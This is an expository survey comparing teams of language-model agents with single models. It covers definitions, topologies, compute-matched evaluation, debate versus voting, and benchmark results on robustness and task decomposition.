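# Teams of AI agents compared with single large models: robustness, relevance and trust

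## Single models and teams of agents

In current artificial intelligence, a multi-agent system is a group of AI programs that divide a task and pass work to one another. The usual alternative is one program that does the whole task. Both run on large language models, often the same one, so they differ in how the work is organised. Supporters expect dividing the work to help, as it does in human organisations. Critics reply that each added agent uses more computation and creates another opportunity for error. Experiments partly support both sides. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured results ranging from 81% better to 70% worse than a single agent's, depending on the task.

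### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, usually a fragment of a word. Developers train the model on trillions of tokens, adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The model generates an answer one token at a time, and the software appends each token to the text before the model generates the next. Each token takes computation, so the number of tokens is a rough measure of the total computation used.

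A model's context is all the text available to it when it generates the next token, including its instructions, the user's request, earlier messages, documents and search results. Contexts have a maximum size, which *RocketSmith* (2026), a paper on 3D-printing rockets with AI agents, puts at 128,000 to over a million tokens for leading models. Models start to have trouble well before they reach the maximum. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a 2025 article by the developer of the Claude models, describes "context rot", in which a model recalls what is in its context less accurately as the context fills. Much of the interest in dividing tasks comes from this weakness.

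A model by itself only produces text. To let it act, developers add software that connects it to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a program that runs code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts, calls this software "scaffolding". An agent is a model that runs inside such software in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps: planning how to make progress, acting through a tool and observing the outcome. A chatbot that answers once and stops is not an agent in this sense. "Planning" here means producing output that would count as planning if a person had written it, and implies nothing about a mind.

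Kim and colleagues define the loop more precisely. An agent holds a history *h*, which at first contains only the task. At each step a decision function π, in practice the language model, maps the history to an action, *a* = π(*h*). The environment returns an observation *o*, and the software appends the pair (*a*, *o*) to the history before the next step. When the history becomes too long for the context, the software shortens it, so the agent can lose its own earlier findings during a long task.

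### One loop or several

Kim and colleagues distinguish single-agent from multi-agent systems by counting these loops. A single-agent system has one loop, in which one instance of a model does all the planning and acting in sequence and keeps one continuous record of the task. A multi-agent system, or team, has two or more agents that communicate, each with its own history. The agents can share the same design. Reid and colleagues count every running copy of an agent separately, because each copy has its own context and can act differently from the others.

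Suppose a user asks for a report that assesses whether a certain company is fit to merge with the user's own firm and gives a recommendation. In transcripts that Kim and colleagues collected from a test of financial analysis, a single agent given this task searched for merger news, looked superficially into the company's official filings, and then spent five more turns following one lead after another. The task divides naturally into four parts, and in the team each part went to a different agent. One covered regulation and news, another the filings, and a third the effect on operations, while a fourth combined the results. This example favors teams, since financial analysis was also where the 81% gain appeared.

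A team's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. Kim and colleagues compare four topologies. In an independent team, three agents would each investigate the company without contact, and a last step would join their reports end to end without comparing them. In a centralized team, an agent called the orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results, and the filings agent and the news agent communicate only with it. In a decentralized team, which has no orchestrator, all the agents exchange messages over several rounds of debate and try to reach a consensus on the merger. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets agents message each other directly, so the filings agent could ask the operations agent about a factory that appears in the accounts.

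| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Source of the final answer | Approximate model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No one | The one loop | *k* |
| Independent | Each agent sends to an aggregator | Outputs joined without comparison | *nk* |
| Centralized | Orchestrator and each agent | The orchestrator | *rnk* |
| Decentralized | Every agent and every other | Consensus after debate | *dnk* |
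| Hybrid | Orchestrator and agents, plus some peers | The orchestrator | *rnk*, plus peer rounds |

Here *k* is the number of steps each agent may take, *n* the number of agents, *r* the number of orchestration rounds and *d* the number of debate rounds. At ten steps per agent, a single agent makes about 10 calls to the model. An independent team of three makes 30, and the other types of team, with three agents and two rounds, make 60 or more. A comparison that ignored this difference would partly measure the effect of extra calls, so Kim and colleagues allowed their single agent proportionally more steps.

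### Where the definition strains

A merger agent that drafts its report, rereads the draft and corrects a figure is still one agent. Kim and colleagues state that self-reflection stays within one loop, however many times the model goes over its own work. The system becomes a team if the draft goes to a second agent with a fresh context and that agent sends back corrections.

Five samples and a vote are harder to classify. The user puts the same question to the same model five times and takes the most common answer. If each sample is a full agent run, counting loops gives five, so the system looks like an independent team with a vote added. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) uses the flow of information to separate the two categories, so that a system is a team once some call to the model reads the output of another line of work. Five separate answers and a fixed counting rule involve no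 such call, so they belong with the single model. If a model reads all five answers and picks one, the system is a team. This rule seems better because voting is the main rival explanation for whatever a team gains, and a definition that counted voting as teamwork would make the two explanations harder to tell apart. The rule does leave the independent topology on the border, because if plain code joins the reports, nothing has passed between agents.

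Some agents start other agents in the same way that they call a search engine. Willison, a software developer and blogger, found by reverse engineering that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, hands certain research tasks to a "sub-agent" through a tool call. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer-service case in which a subagent goes through a full order history and returns only the 50 to 100 tokens that the main agent needs. To the main agent, this looks the same as a database query. These systems are teams because a loop with its own context runs behind the call. They are among the most common teams in use. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that deliberately connected agents were rare, but that coding tools that start parallel workers were an exception.

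One model can also play all the parts in a single conversation, first as filings analyst, then as news analyst, then as editor. By the loop count this is one agent, yet it may do exactly what a team does. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) contains a proof that one conversation can reproduce a team whose members all use the same model, given three conditions:

- The tools always have the same effects for the same inputs.
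- The choice of who goes next depends only on the visible history and the tool outputs.
- The model generates text deterministically, or both systems share the same random numbers.

At every step, both systems give the same model the same role instructions and the same history, so each possible next message has the same probability in both, and by induction so does each possible transcript. The single conversation also usually takes less computation, because it can reuse the results for text the model has already processed. The proof assumes that each role can see the running history, so it does not by itself cover a team whose members each hold only their own part of the evidence. It also cannot cover a team built from different models.

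A model with mixture-of-experts layers is clearly one agent, despite the name. These layers, found in many large models, contain several parallel subnetworks, the "experts", and a small router that sends each token through a few of them. The experts have no tools or contexts of their own, and their outputs merge into one prediction of the next token, so there is only one loop however many experts the model contains.

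### Hopes and doubts in the field

Multi-agent research is much older than language models. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) traces it to the late 1980s and early 1990s in the agents chapter of its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research. Early researchers envisioned programs that would cooperate and negotiate on behalf of their users, but the panel says applications fell short of that vision.

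The panel hopes that the language-model version, if built modularly from separate components with defined jobs, should be more transparent and adaptable, and better suited to work where people need explanations and have to trust the result. It also worries that turning language models into agents may produce needlessly complex architectures that use a lot of computing power. These views are compatible, because a modular design can still have more modules than its task needs.

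The panel also surveyed the research community, with 475 respondents across all its topics. On agents, 51.5% held that multi-agent designs with language models are essential for sustainable AI. In further support of teams, 42.33% disagreed that such designs add unnecessary complexity, though this figure doesn't show how many of the rest agreed and how many had no firm view. Asked about difficulties, 59.28% named a lack of interpretability, although modular design is supposed to make systems easier to interpret. At this stage, designers were aiming for transparency but had not yet demonstrated it.

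### The case for teams in five premises

Comparing single models with teams of agents requires fixed definitions of four terms. Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs contain errors, a component fails or the workload grows. Relevance is how far an output addresses the user's request, regardless of whether it is correct; an accurate history of the company's logo would not help the merger team. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds over repeated use under stated conditions. Trust is warranted when people's reliance on a system matches its tested reliability. This definition is deliberately narrow because 59% of respondents in the AAAI survey considered trustworthiness, as the field currently formulates it, ill-defined.

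Supporters seldom set out their argument premise by premise, but it comes to something like this:

1. The parts of a task are easier than the whole.
2. Different agents err independently enough for their errors to cancel.
3. The team catches errors before it passes them on.
4. The user's request and the facts needed to answer it survive each handoff, the passing of a task or result from one agent to another.
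5. People can inspect and test a modular system piece by piece.

Therefore a team's work will be more robust and more relevant than a single model's, and will deserve more trust.

The claim that parts are easier has the most intuitive support. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a request for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. A team of agents split up the list and found the answers, while a single agent, searching slowly in sequence, failed. Anthropic concedes that teams are a poor fit when all agents need the same context or when the parts depend heavily on one another, and it puts most coding tasks in this group. The merger report falls somewhere between, because agents can work on filings and news at the same time, but the synthesis has to wait for both.

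Errors can cancel only where several agents cover the same ground, and dividing the work tends to remove that overlap. If one agent reads the filings and misstates the company's debt, the news agent cannot outvote it, because it never looked at the filings. Overlap means that the team does the same work more than once, and even then the agents' errors may not be independent, since most current teams run on one model throughout. Reid and colleagues point out that a single flaw can be repeated in every copy of an agent.

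The agent that receives the filings report must then catch the debt error, but not every topology has such an agent. The independent team in Kim and colleagues' experiments has no checking step by design. A centralized team has an orchestrator, but if the orchestrator receives only a summary, it can check only what the summary contains.

Summaries complicate the fourth premise. According to Anthropic, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens on its search and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The design is attractive because it keeps the main agent's context clear, but it also means that the main agent doesn't see most of what the subagent found. The main agent's instructions can also leave out information that subagents need. When Anthropic's lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent explored the car-chip crisis of 2021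 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. In the merger case, suppose the user has said that the deal makes sense only if the company keeps its largest customer. If the orchestrator omits this from its instructions, the filings agent may pass over a clause that lets the customer leave after a change of ownership, and still return an accurate summary of the filings.

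Modularity does let a tester check each agent separately. One can run the filings agent alone on a company whose accounts are well known and mark its work. But such a test would not reveal the missing customer clause, because the filings agent followed its instructions. Reid and colleagues therefore argue that failures in multi-agent systems do not break down into failures of individual agents, and that oversight has to cover the whole system.

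## Separating cooperation from extra computation

The usual test of these premises is unfair because it compares a team's score with that of the same model called only once per question. If the team scores higher, the reason may be cooperation or the extra computation. Five agents that talk for three rounds make fifteen calls to the model per question, and models tend to answer more accurately with more calls even when no agent reads another's work.

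Anthropic reports that agents in its research system typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and teams of agents about fifteen times as many. A team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test, but Anthropic does not report giving the two equal budgets. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

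The case for teams depends on whether the gain comes from cooperation or from using more tokens, though a customer who only wants the answer may not care. If the extra tokens explain the gain, a single model with the same number of tokens might do as well without handoffs. Anthropic's answer is that some tasks need more tokens than one agent can handle.

### More samples, more thinking, more agents

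In the merger case, a user might ask whether a certain clause lets the largest customer leave after a change of ownership. The user could ask the model five times and count the answers, ask once and let the model reason at greater length, or have five agents each answer, read one another's answers and revise their own. Only the third method involves cooperation, but all three use more computation than a quick answer and may be more accurate.

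Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calls these methods "more samples", "more thinking" and "more agents". Under the earlier rule about the flow of information, only "more agents" gives a call to the model another line of work as input.

Sampling helps because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one, voting across several attempts will usually select it. Many papers on teams leave out this effect because they compare the team with a single greedy pass, in which the model answers once and always picks the most probable next token.

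*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured the effects of sampling and debate separately. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks and then debated for two rounds, with a majority vote taken before and after the debate. Across all fourteen pairings of the benchmarks with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 0.670 for a single run, 0.747 for the vote before the debate and 0.715 for the vote after it.

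Voting on the agents' first answers raised accuracy by 7.6 percentage points over a single run, but debate then lowered it by 3.1 points, leaving a net gain of 4.5. On these tasks, debate usually changed accuracy little and occasionally reduced it a lot. It beat the early vote in six of the fourteen model-task pairs, tied in one and trailed in seven, with a median difference of under one point. Much of the average loss comes from Qwen on arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 99% to 76%. Without that pair, debate trails the early vote by 1.6 points. Longer debates did no better, averaging about 69.5% after three rounds and 69.1% after five.

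### When a gain may be credited

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's method, Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation (PACE), published in November 2026, turns this kind of reasoning into a general rule. It starts from a record of six resources for each system: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools or checkers. No comparison can hold all six equal, so researchers have to name the ones they will match before they see the results. PACE then places each comparison in one of four categories according to what the single model was given:

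- **Category A:** one greedy pass.
- **Category B:** several samples and a vote, with no check that the total cost is equal.
- **Category C:** the same limit on a named resource, such as thinking tokens or steps.
- **Category D:** a range of budgets, so that the team's score can be read against the single model's at a similar cost.

A team can be credited with a gain only if it outscores a baseline that used at least as much of the named resources. A baseline that used no more than the team and scored at least as high rules out a gain. Any other comparison leaves the question open. In Choi and colleagues' data, the early vote is part of the debate, so it must have used fewer resources. It also scored higher on average, which rules out an average gain from talking. A debate that merely beats a greedy pass can't be credited with a gain, because it used more of every resource.

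A gain credited to cooperation holds only against the single-model baseline tested, because someone might still find a better way for a single model to use the same amount of computation.

Matching tokens requires knowing how many samples one debate is worth. Suppose *K* agents work for *T* rounds, counting the first round, in which they answer alone. Let *r* be the share of a sample's tokens that belong to the answer and not to the prompt. If each agent in later rounds reads the other agents' latest answers, the debate costs as many tokens as *k* independent samples, where

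*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*.

The first term is the number of calls, each of which uses about as many tokens as one sample. The second is the extra reading. In every round after the first, each of the *K* agents reads *K* − 1 answers, and each answer adds a fraction *r* of a sample. With five agents, three rounds and *r* = 0.2, as with a 400-token prompt and a 100-token answer, the calls add up to 15 samples and the reading to 2 × 5 × 4 × 0.2 = 8. The debate therefore uses as many tokens as 23 samples, or 30 if the agents reread the whole history each time. The debates of Choi and colleagues had this structure, with opening answers and two further rounds. At the same value of *r*, their vote over five answers would have used less than a quarter of the debate's tokens.

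Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, which favors teams on open-ended work, since five merger reports will all be different. For such work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing a team with the simplest system that can combine these outputs, with both using the same number of tokens. The simpler system produces several independent drafts and uses one further model call to combine them. By the definition used here, that system is already a small team, so the comparison would test whether a more elaborate team adds anything.

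### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these categories to the published tables of nine studies, which together cover 516 team configurations. Some studies report several baselines, so a configuration can appear in more than one row below.

| Baseline for the single model | Comparisons | Mean difference, team minus single model | Team ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy pass (A) | 358 | −3.2 points | 37% |
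| Several samples (B) | 360 | −5.1 points | 24% |
| Matched resource (C) | 114 | −1.2 points | 32% |
| Range of budgets (D) | 2 | +2.0 points | both |

The clearest evidence comes from configurations that were compared with both a greedy and a sampled baseline. In 123 of 318 such pairs, the team beat the single model's greedy pass. In 53 of those 123, the advantage disappeared once the single model could take several samples. The stronger baseline mainly removed doubtful wins, since most of the 53 were small and only 15 were larger than chance would readily produce.

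In 356 of the 516 configurations, a baseline that used no more of a known resource did at least as well as the team. The team was ahead at an equal limit or a lower cost in 51, and the other 109 were undetermined. Teams were on average 4.2 points behind in the comparisons with sampled and matched baselines.

These averages describe the nine studies, not the typical effect of a team. Six of the nine are skeptical audits, designed to test whether teams deserve their reputation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five studies without a systematic search. The study by Zhang and colleagues supplies 180 of the 516 configurations and has the worst results for teams. Without it, the average against a greedy pass changes from −3.2 to −0.5 points, and the combined average for sampled and matched baselines from −4.2 to −2.9. The study by Jwalapuram and colleagues reports the single model's best score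 across several entries, which biases the comparison against teams.

The table also does not show the effect of steadily strengthening the baseline, because its rows come from different studies. The matched row is based on only two studies, one of them by Kim and colleagues, with twenty tasks per comparison.

Results may also depend on who runs the test. Ke and colleagues measured a gain of 8.9 points for a method they introduced, but a later audit found a loss of 2.4 points. The two tests used different baselines, so the discrepancy doesn't prove bias, but it is a reason to distrust a gain that only a method's inventors have measured.

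Unequal access to tools can distort a comparison as much as unequal token use. On one benchmark in Jwalapuram and colleagues' study, a team designed by human experts scored 96.5%, while the same model sampled five times, with a vote on the answer, scored 57.0%. The expert team had tools made for the task, so a fair test of its division of labor would give the single agent those tools too.

### The same model on the same questions

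To avoid comparing across studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a controlled test with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects with up to ten options per question. The model produced sixteen independent samples for each question. The first five also served as the opening round of a three-round debate among five agents, so the debate and the vote shared those five samples.

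| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy pass | 40.8% | 1,172 |
| Vote over sixteen samples | 58.1% | 13,982 |
| Debate, five agents and three rounds | 56.7% | 19,571 |
| Mixture-of-agents, two layers | 50.8% | 13,409 |

In a mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model propose answers, and another call combines them into one answer. Larger versions add more layers of proposers, each of which receives the previous layer's answers.

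Debate scored almost 16 points higher than the greedy pass, but the vote scored slightly higher still and used fewer tokens. A paper that left out the vote would make debate look impressive. The 95% interval for debate's difference from the vote runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points, so the test can't exclude a modest benefit from debate. The interval for the mixture-of-agents runs from −11.8 to −2.8, entirely below zero, so the test does exclude a benefit over the vote.

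To test whether the content of the messages mattered, the agents also held a placebo debate, in which they received messages from debates about other questions. Accuracy was 55.0%, only 1.7 points lower than with the real messages. If the agents had voted on their opening answers instead of debating, they would have used 78% fewer tokens, and accuracy would have fallen by an estimated 0.8 points, well within the margin of error.

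The greedy pass gave no readable answer on 16% of the questions, compared with about 7% for the individual samples. The scoring counted these as errors, so part of the 16-point gain may reflect better-formatted answers. The test also doesn't show whether more thinking helps, because this model has no separate thinking mode and used slightly fewer tokens when told to think longer. The main limitation is that the model is small, with 8 billion parameters. A stronger model might make better use of another agent's objections, or might need them less. All agents in this test saw the same question. The discussion of agreement below covers a separate PACE test in which each agent held different evidence.

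### The argument for a single context

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect such results. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in a single agent's context, and *M* the messages from which a team's last agent works. The other agents write those messages from the same material, so *M* = *g*(*C*), where *g* may include some randomness. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

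*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I*(*Y*; *X*) is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Processing material can lose information about the answer but can't create any.

In the merger case, suppose the team's last agent reads three summaries and recommends for or against the deal. A single agent with all the underlying documents could write the same three summaries and, using only those summaries, follow the same procedure to reach a recommendation. It would then be wrong exactly as often as the team. Since it could also use the documents in some better way, its lowest achievable error rate can't be higher than the team's.

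The proof assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, but real models don't, as the earlier discussion of context rot showed. Tran and Kiela represent what the model effectively takes in as a degraded context, *C̃*. The theorem guarantees that the full context, *C*, holds at least as much information as the messages, but *C̃* may hold less. If a long record confuses the single agent, a team that filters it well may do better.

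The argument has two other gaps. First, it assumes that the team's messages derive from material the single agent also has. If a subagent finds a document the single agent never opens, it adds new information, so the inequality no longer applies. Second, the theorem covers the information available but not the work of extracting it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result for agents that all receive the same evidence, but notes that it does not settle whether debate or voting is better at equal tokens. A chess position contains everything needed to find the best move, yet players still benefit from more time to think. Discussion among agents could be an efficient way to use extra computation, but only experiments can show whether it is.

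Tran and Kiela's experiments used questions that require several linked facts, taken from the FRAMES and MuSiQue benchmarks. They tested four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single agent received the whole allowance of thinking tokens, which covers intermediate reasoning but not prompts or final answers. Each of five team designs divided the same allowance among its members. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, workers take them in order and an aggregator writes the answer. The debate team has an aggregator and two debaters, who each answer the question and criticize the other's answer. The table gives accuracy averaged over the models and benchmarks.

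| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.380 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.388 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.403 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.420 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.420 |

The teams' lead at 100 tokens means little, since neither kind of system could finish a useful chain of reasoning. From 500 tokens upward the single agent leads on average, but its margin over debate is small and falls to 0.6 points at the largest budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, is a partial exception. On MuSiQue, the harder benchmark, debate with this model scored 3 to 5 points above the standard single agent at every limit from 500 tokens up. The single agent closed most of that gap at several limits when instructed to consider different interpretations before answering.

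Tran and Kiela consider the sequential team the cleanest test of message passing because it reasons in order, as the single agent does. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes it as more thinking by one system rather than teamwork. Without the sequential team, the study's average difference moves from slightly against teams to slightly in their favor (+0.2 points), but only because of the 100-token results.

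The budgets were upper limits. At a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged roughly 260 tokens of visible thinking as a single agent and 530 as a sequential team. The team did worse despite more visible thinking, which strengthens the result. Tran and Kiela's error analysis suggests why. The team mentioned about twice as many people, places and other entities. In 72 cases this turned up an answer that the single agent had missed, but in 124 the team drifted or lost the answer while the single agent stayed close to the question.

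To test the prediction about degraded context, Tran and Kiela damaged the text given to Qwen3-30B. The single agent stayed ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70%. Masking tokens gave a similar pattern. Deleting tokens narrowed the gap, but the single agent was slightly ahead again at the heaviest level. It also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic. This last condition looks most like the common problem of a long search history full of irrelevant material, so the experiment gives only weak support for using teams to solve that problem.

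### A result in favor of teams

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached the opposite conclusion on the same MMLU-Pro benchmark. They tried 34 configurations with different numbers of samples, agents, rounds and layers, and plotted accuracy against compute. On 1,000 questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 64.3% with a single chain of reasoning and 68.7% with the best vote, which used ten samples. Debate with four agents and two rounds scored 70.0%, and a mixture-of-agents with five proposers and four layers scored 71.4%. These scores were 1.3 and 2.7 points higher than voting at comparable compute. Voting stopped improving at about ten samples, while the mixture-of-agents kept improving up to about twenty times the compute of a single chain.

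This study, which accounts carefully for cost, supplies the PACE audit's only positive average against a baseline stronger than a greedy pass. Part of the disagreement is over how to measure cost. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time, and models read much faster than they write. A chip can process a whole prompt at once, but it has to load the model's weights again for each new token of an answer. By the paper's formulas and hardware figures, writing a token takes about twelve times as long as reading one. Because teams do a great deal of reading, the debate in the worked example above is equivalent to about 17 samples by running time, compared with 23 by token count. Both measures are valid, and a user who pays by the token and one who owns the chips could rationally choose different systems.

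The studies also differed in the single-agent alternatives they compared with teams. Tran and Kiela used models that can reason at length, so their single agent could use a large computing budget well. Wunderlich and colleagues studied only models without that ability. To give a model more thinking, they used self-refinement, in which the model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, and this scored below the single chain. They leave open whether reasoning models would change the ranking.

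Model size does not seem to explain why mixture-of-agents trailed voting by 7 points in the PACE test but led by almost 3 here. Wunderlich and colleagues also ran the 8-billion-parameter model, and their mixture-of-agents scored 51.2%, close to the 50.8% in the PACE test, though with more layers. The voting results differed more. None of their methods with the small model, including voting, reached 53%, while the PACE vote reached 58.1%. Chance could account for some of this gap, since the PACE test had only 250 questions. The rest may come from how each study extracted the final answer. Such details could reverse a difference of a few points between a team and a vote.

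The margins in favor of teams are also close to the noise. Each accuracy figure from Wunderlich and colleagues has a 95% interval of about ±3 points. They reasonably reply that the pattern recurs across neighboring configurations and on a second benchmark. But they compared the best scores from many settings on the same questions, and a team has two parameters to tune, compared with one for a vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated an extreme case with twenty team designs, none truly better than the baseline. Choosing the best performer and trusting its score on the questions used to choose it produced a false win 25% of the time. Testing it on fresh questions cut this to 2%.

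*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how teams and single agents compare outside these narrow settings, using a larger model. It tested a single agent and six published team designs, all running GPT-4.1, on 3,302 items from ten benchmarks. Five of the six teams scored below the single agent, by 1.7 to 8.8 points. Two of these also used more tokens than the single agent, 1.39 times as many for a debate team and 4.34 times as many for a discussion team called ChatEval, so PACE's rule excludes an overall gain for them. The other three used fewer tokens than the single agent, and might have compared better with one limited to the same number. The sixth team, EvoAgent, which repeatedly modifies its agents' instructions, scored 3 points above the single agent with 1.27 times the tokens. Under PACE's rule that gain is undetermined, because the single agent might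 have closed the gap with the extra tokens.

Fu and colleagues also report one gain that does meet the rule on tokens. They used the 165 validation tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves searching the web, reading files and using tools. A team called Jarvis, in which a controller plans the work and assigns parts of it to executors, solved 77 tasks. The single agent solved 62 with more tokens, and EvoAgent solved 60 with over three times as many tokens as the single agent. They ran each system only once, so the exact margin is uncertain. But unlike most of the questions in this section, these tasks require finding evidence that isn't in the prompt, and parts of that search can be assigned to different agents.

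## Which tasks gain from being divided

The GAIA tasks on which Jarvis beat a single agent require a lot of searching, which is easy to divide. Three people can look for a lost key in three rooms at once, but they can't write a proof faster by each writing every third line. The premise that the parts of a task are easier than the whole is therefore true of only some tasks.

A task is decomposable to the extent that agents can do its parts without waiting for one another. The merger report is largely decomposable, because only the recommendation has to wait for the other parts. Working in parallel saves time but doesn't necessarily make any part easier. A part becomes easier when, for example, its agent has much less to read, and that can help even if agents do the parts one after another.

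### The limit on speed

Computer scientists have a formula for the time saved, Amdahl's law, which they developed for machines with several processors. Suppose a fraction *p* of a job can run in parallel and the rest has to run in sequence. With *s* agents, the sequential part takes as long as before, and the parallel part takes 1/*s* of its former time. The speedup, or the old time divided by the new, is

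*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If 90% of an hour's job can run in parallel, five agents give a speedup of 1/(0.1 + 0.18), or about 3.6, and finish in 17 minutes. Twenty agents give a speedup of 6.9. The speedup can't exceed 10, however many agents are used, because six minutes of the work are sequential. If only half the job can run in parallel, five agents give a speedup of 1.7 and the limit is 2.

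In the merger case, suppose three equally long investigations make up 90% of the work and the synthesis makes up the rest. Three agents would finish 2.5 times as fast as one. A fourth would save no more time unless the investigations themselves could be split.

Amdahl's law assumes that the parallel work divides evenly and that coordination takes no time, so real teams should usually fall short of the speedup it predicts. The law also covers only time, not whether a team's answer is better or worse than a single model's.

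### Coding teams against the law

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested the law on teams of one to five agents. The three coding jobs were writing a library of mathematical functions, analyzing simulated data and producing an image file. Each job had twenty subtasks and came in three versions. In the highly parallel version, eighteen subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain and ten were independent. In the highly serial version, sixteen depended on one another. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

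When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, teams gained most on the parallel jobs, less on the mixed ones and almost nothing on the serial ones, as predicted. Even on the parallel jobs, the typical speedup was 2.19, significantly below the limit set by Amdahl's law. Teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no significant gap. Mieczkowski and colleagues present team scaling as following the classical laws in the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. The preprint's data fit a weaker claim, that Amdahl's law sets an upper limit that only some models approach.

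On serial tasks, the preassigned teams ran only 1.13 times as fast as a single agent but used 5.83 times as many tokens.

When agents in another experiment chose their own subtasks, most of the benefit disappeared. The median speedup across all jobs was 0.88, compared with 1.36 for the preassigned teams, so the typical self-organizing team took longer than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at once, overwrote a teammate's finished file, or started a subtask before the one it depended on. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Larger teams used more tokens but were no faster. However, choosing tasks freely let fast agents pick up work from slow ones, and the median gap between the slowest agent and the average fell from 2.6 seconds to 1.4.

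The preassigned condition makes teams look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers already knew which subtasks depended on which. On a real job, an orchestrator has to work this out and may get it wrong. Open-ended work such as a merger report also has dependencies that appear only partway through, as when a clause in the filings changes what the news agent should look for.

### Six kinds of task

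Kim and colleagues tested how dividing a task affects accuracy, which Amdahl's law does not cover. They ran nine models in five arrangements on four benchmarks, and eight models in the same arrangements on two more, for 260 configurations in total. The models came from OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet series. Teams generally had three working agents, plus an orchestrator if the arrangement required one.

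The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark and the relative change for two of the four kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Work | Single agent | Centralized team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for an entry-level analyst | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Combining facts from many web pages | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
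| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative, so the 80.8% gain is a rise in success from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the 70% loss is a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. Decentralized teams gained 9.2% on web search and 5.6% on office tasks, doing slightly better than centralized teams on both. The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%, but few individual results were close to that average.

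Transcripts from the two extremes suggest that the difference depends on whether the work divides naturally. In the merger question described earlier, which comes from Finance Agent, several agents can split the sources among themselves. One PlanCraft task was to craft a diorite wall, which needs six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three pattern. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. But looking up the recipe takes one instant step, and every agent can already see the inventory, so dividing the task didn't make it any easier. The agents also used tokens reporting to one another on a job that needed only a few actions.

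This explanation came after the results. Kim and colleagues give each benchmark a complexity score, but the score partly reflects how badly teams had done on it, so it can't independently predict where teams will do badly. The scores are also almost the same for Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419), which had opposite results. Mieczkowski and colleagues set the dependencies before running any agents, so they provide better evidence that task structure matters, though for speed and not for accuracy.

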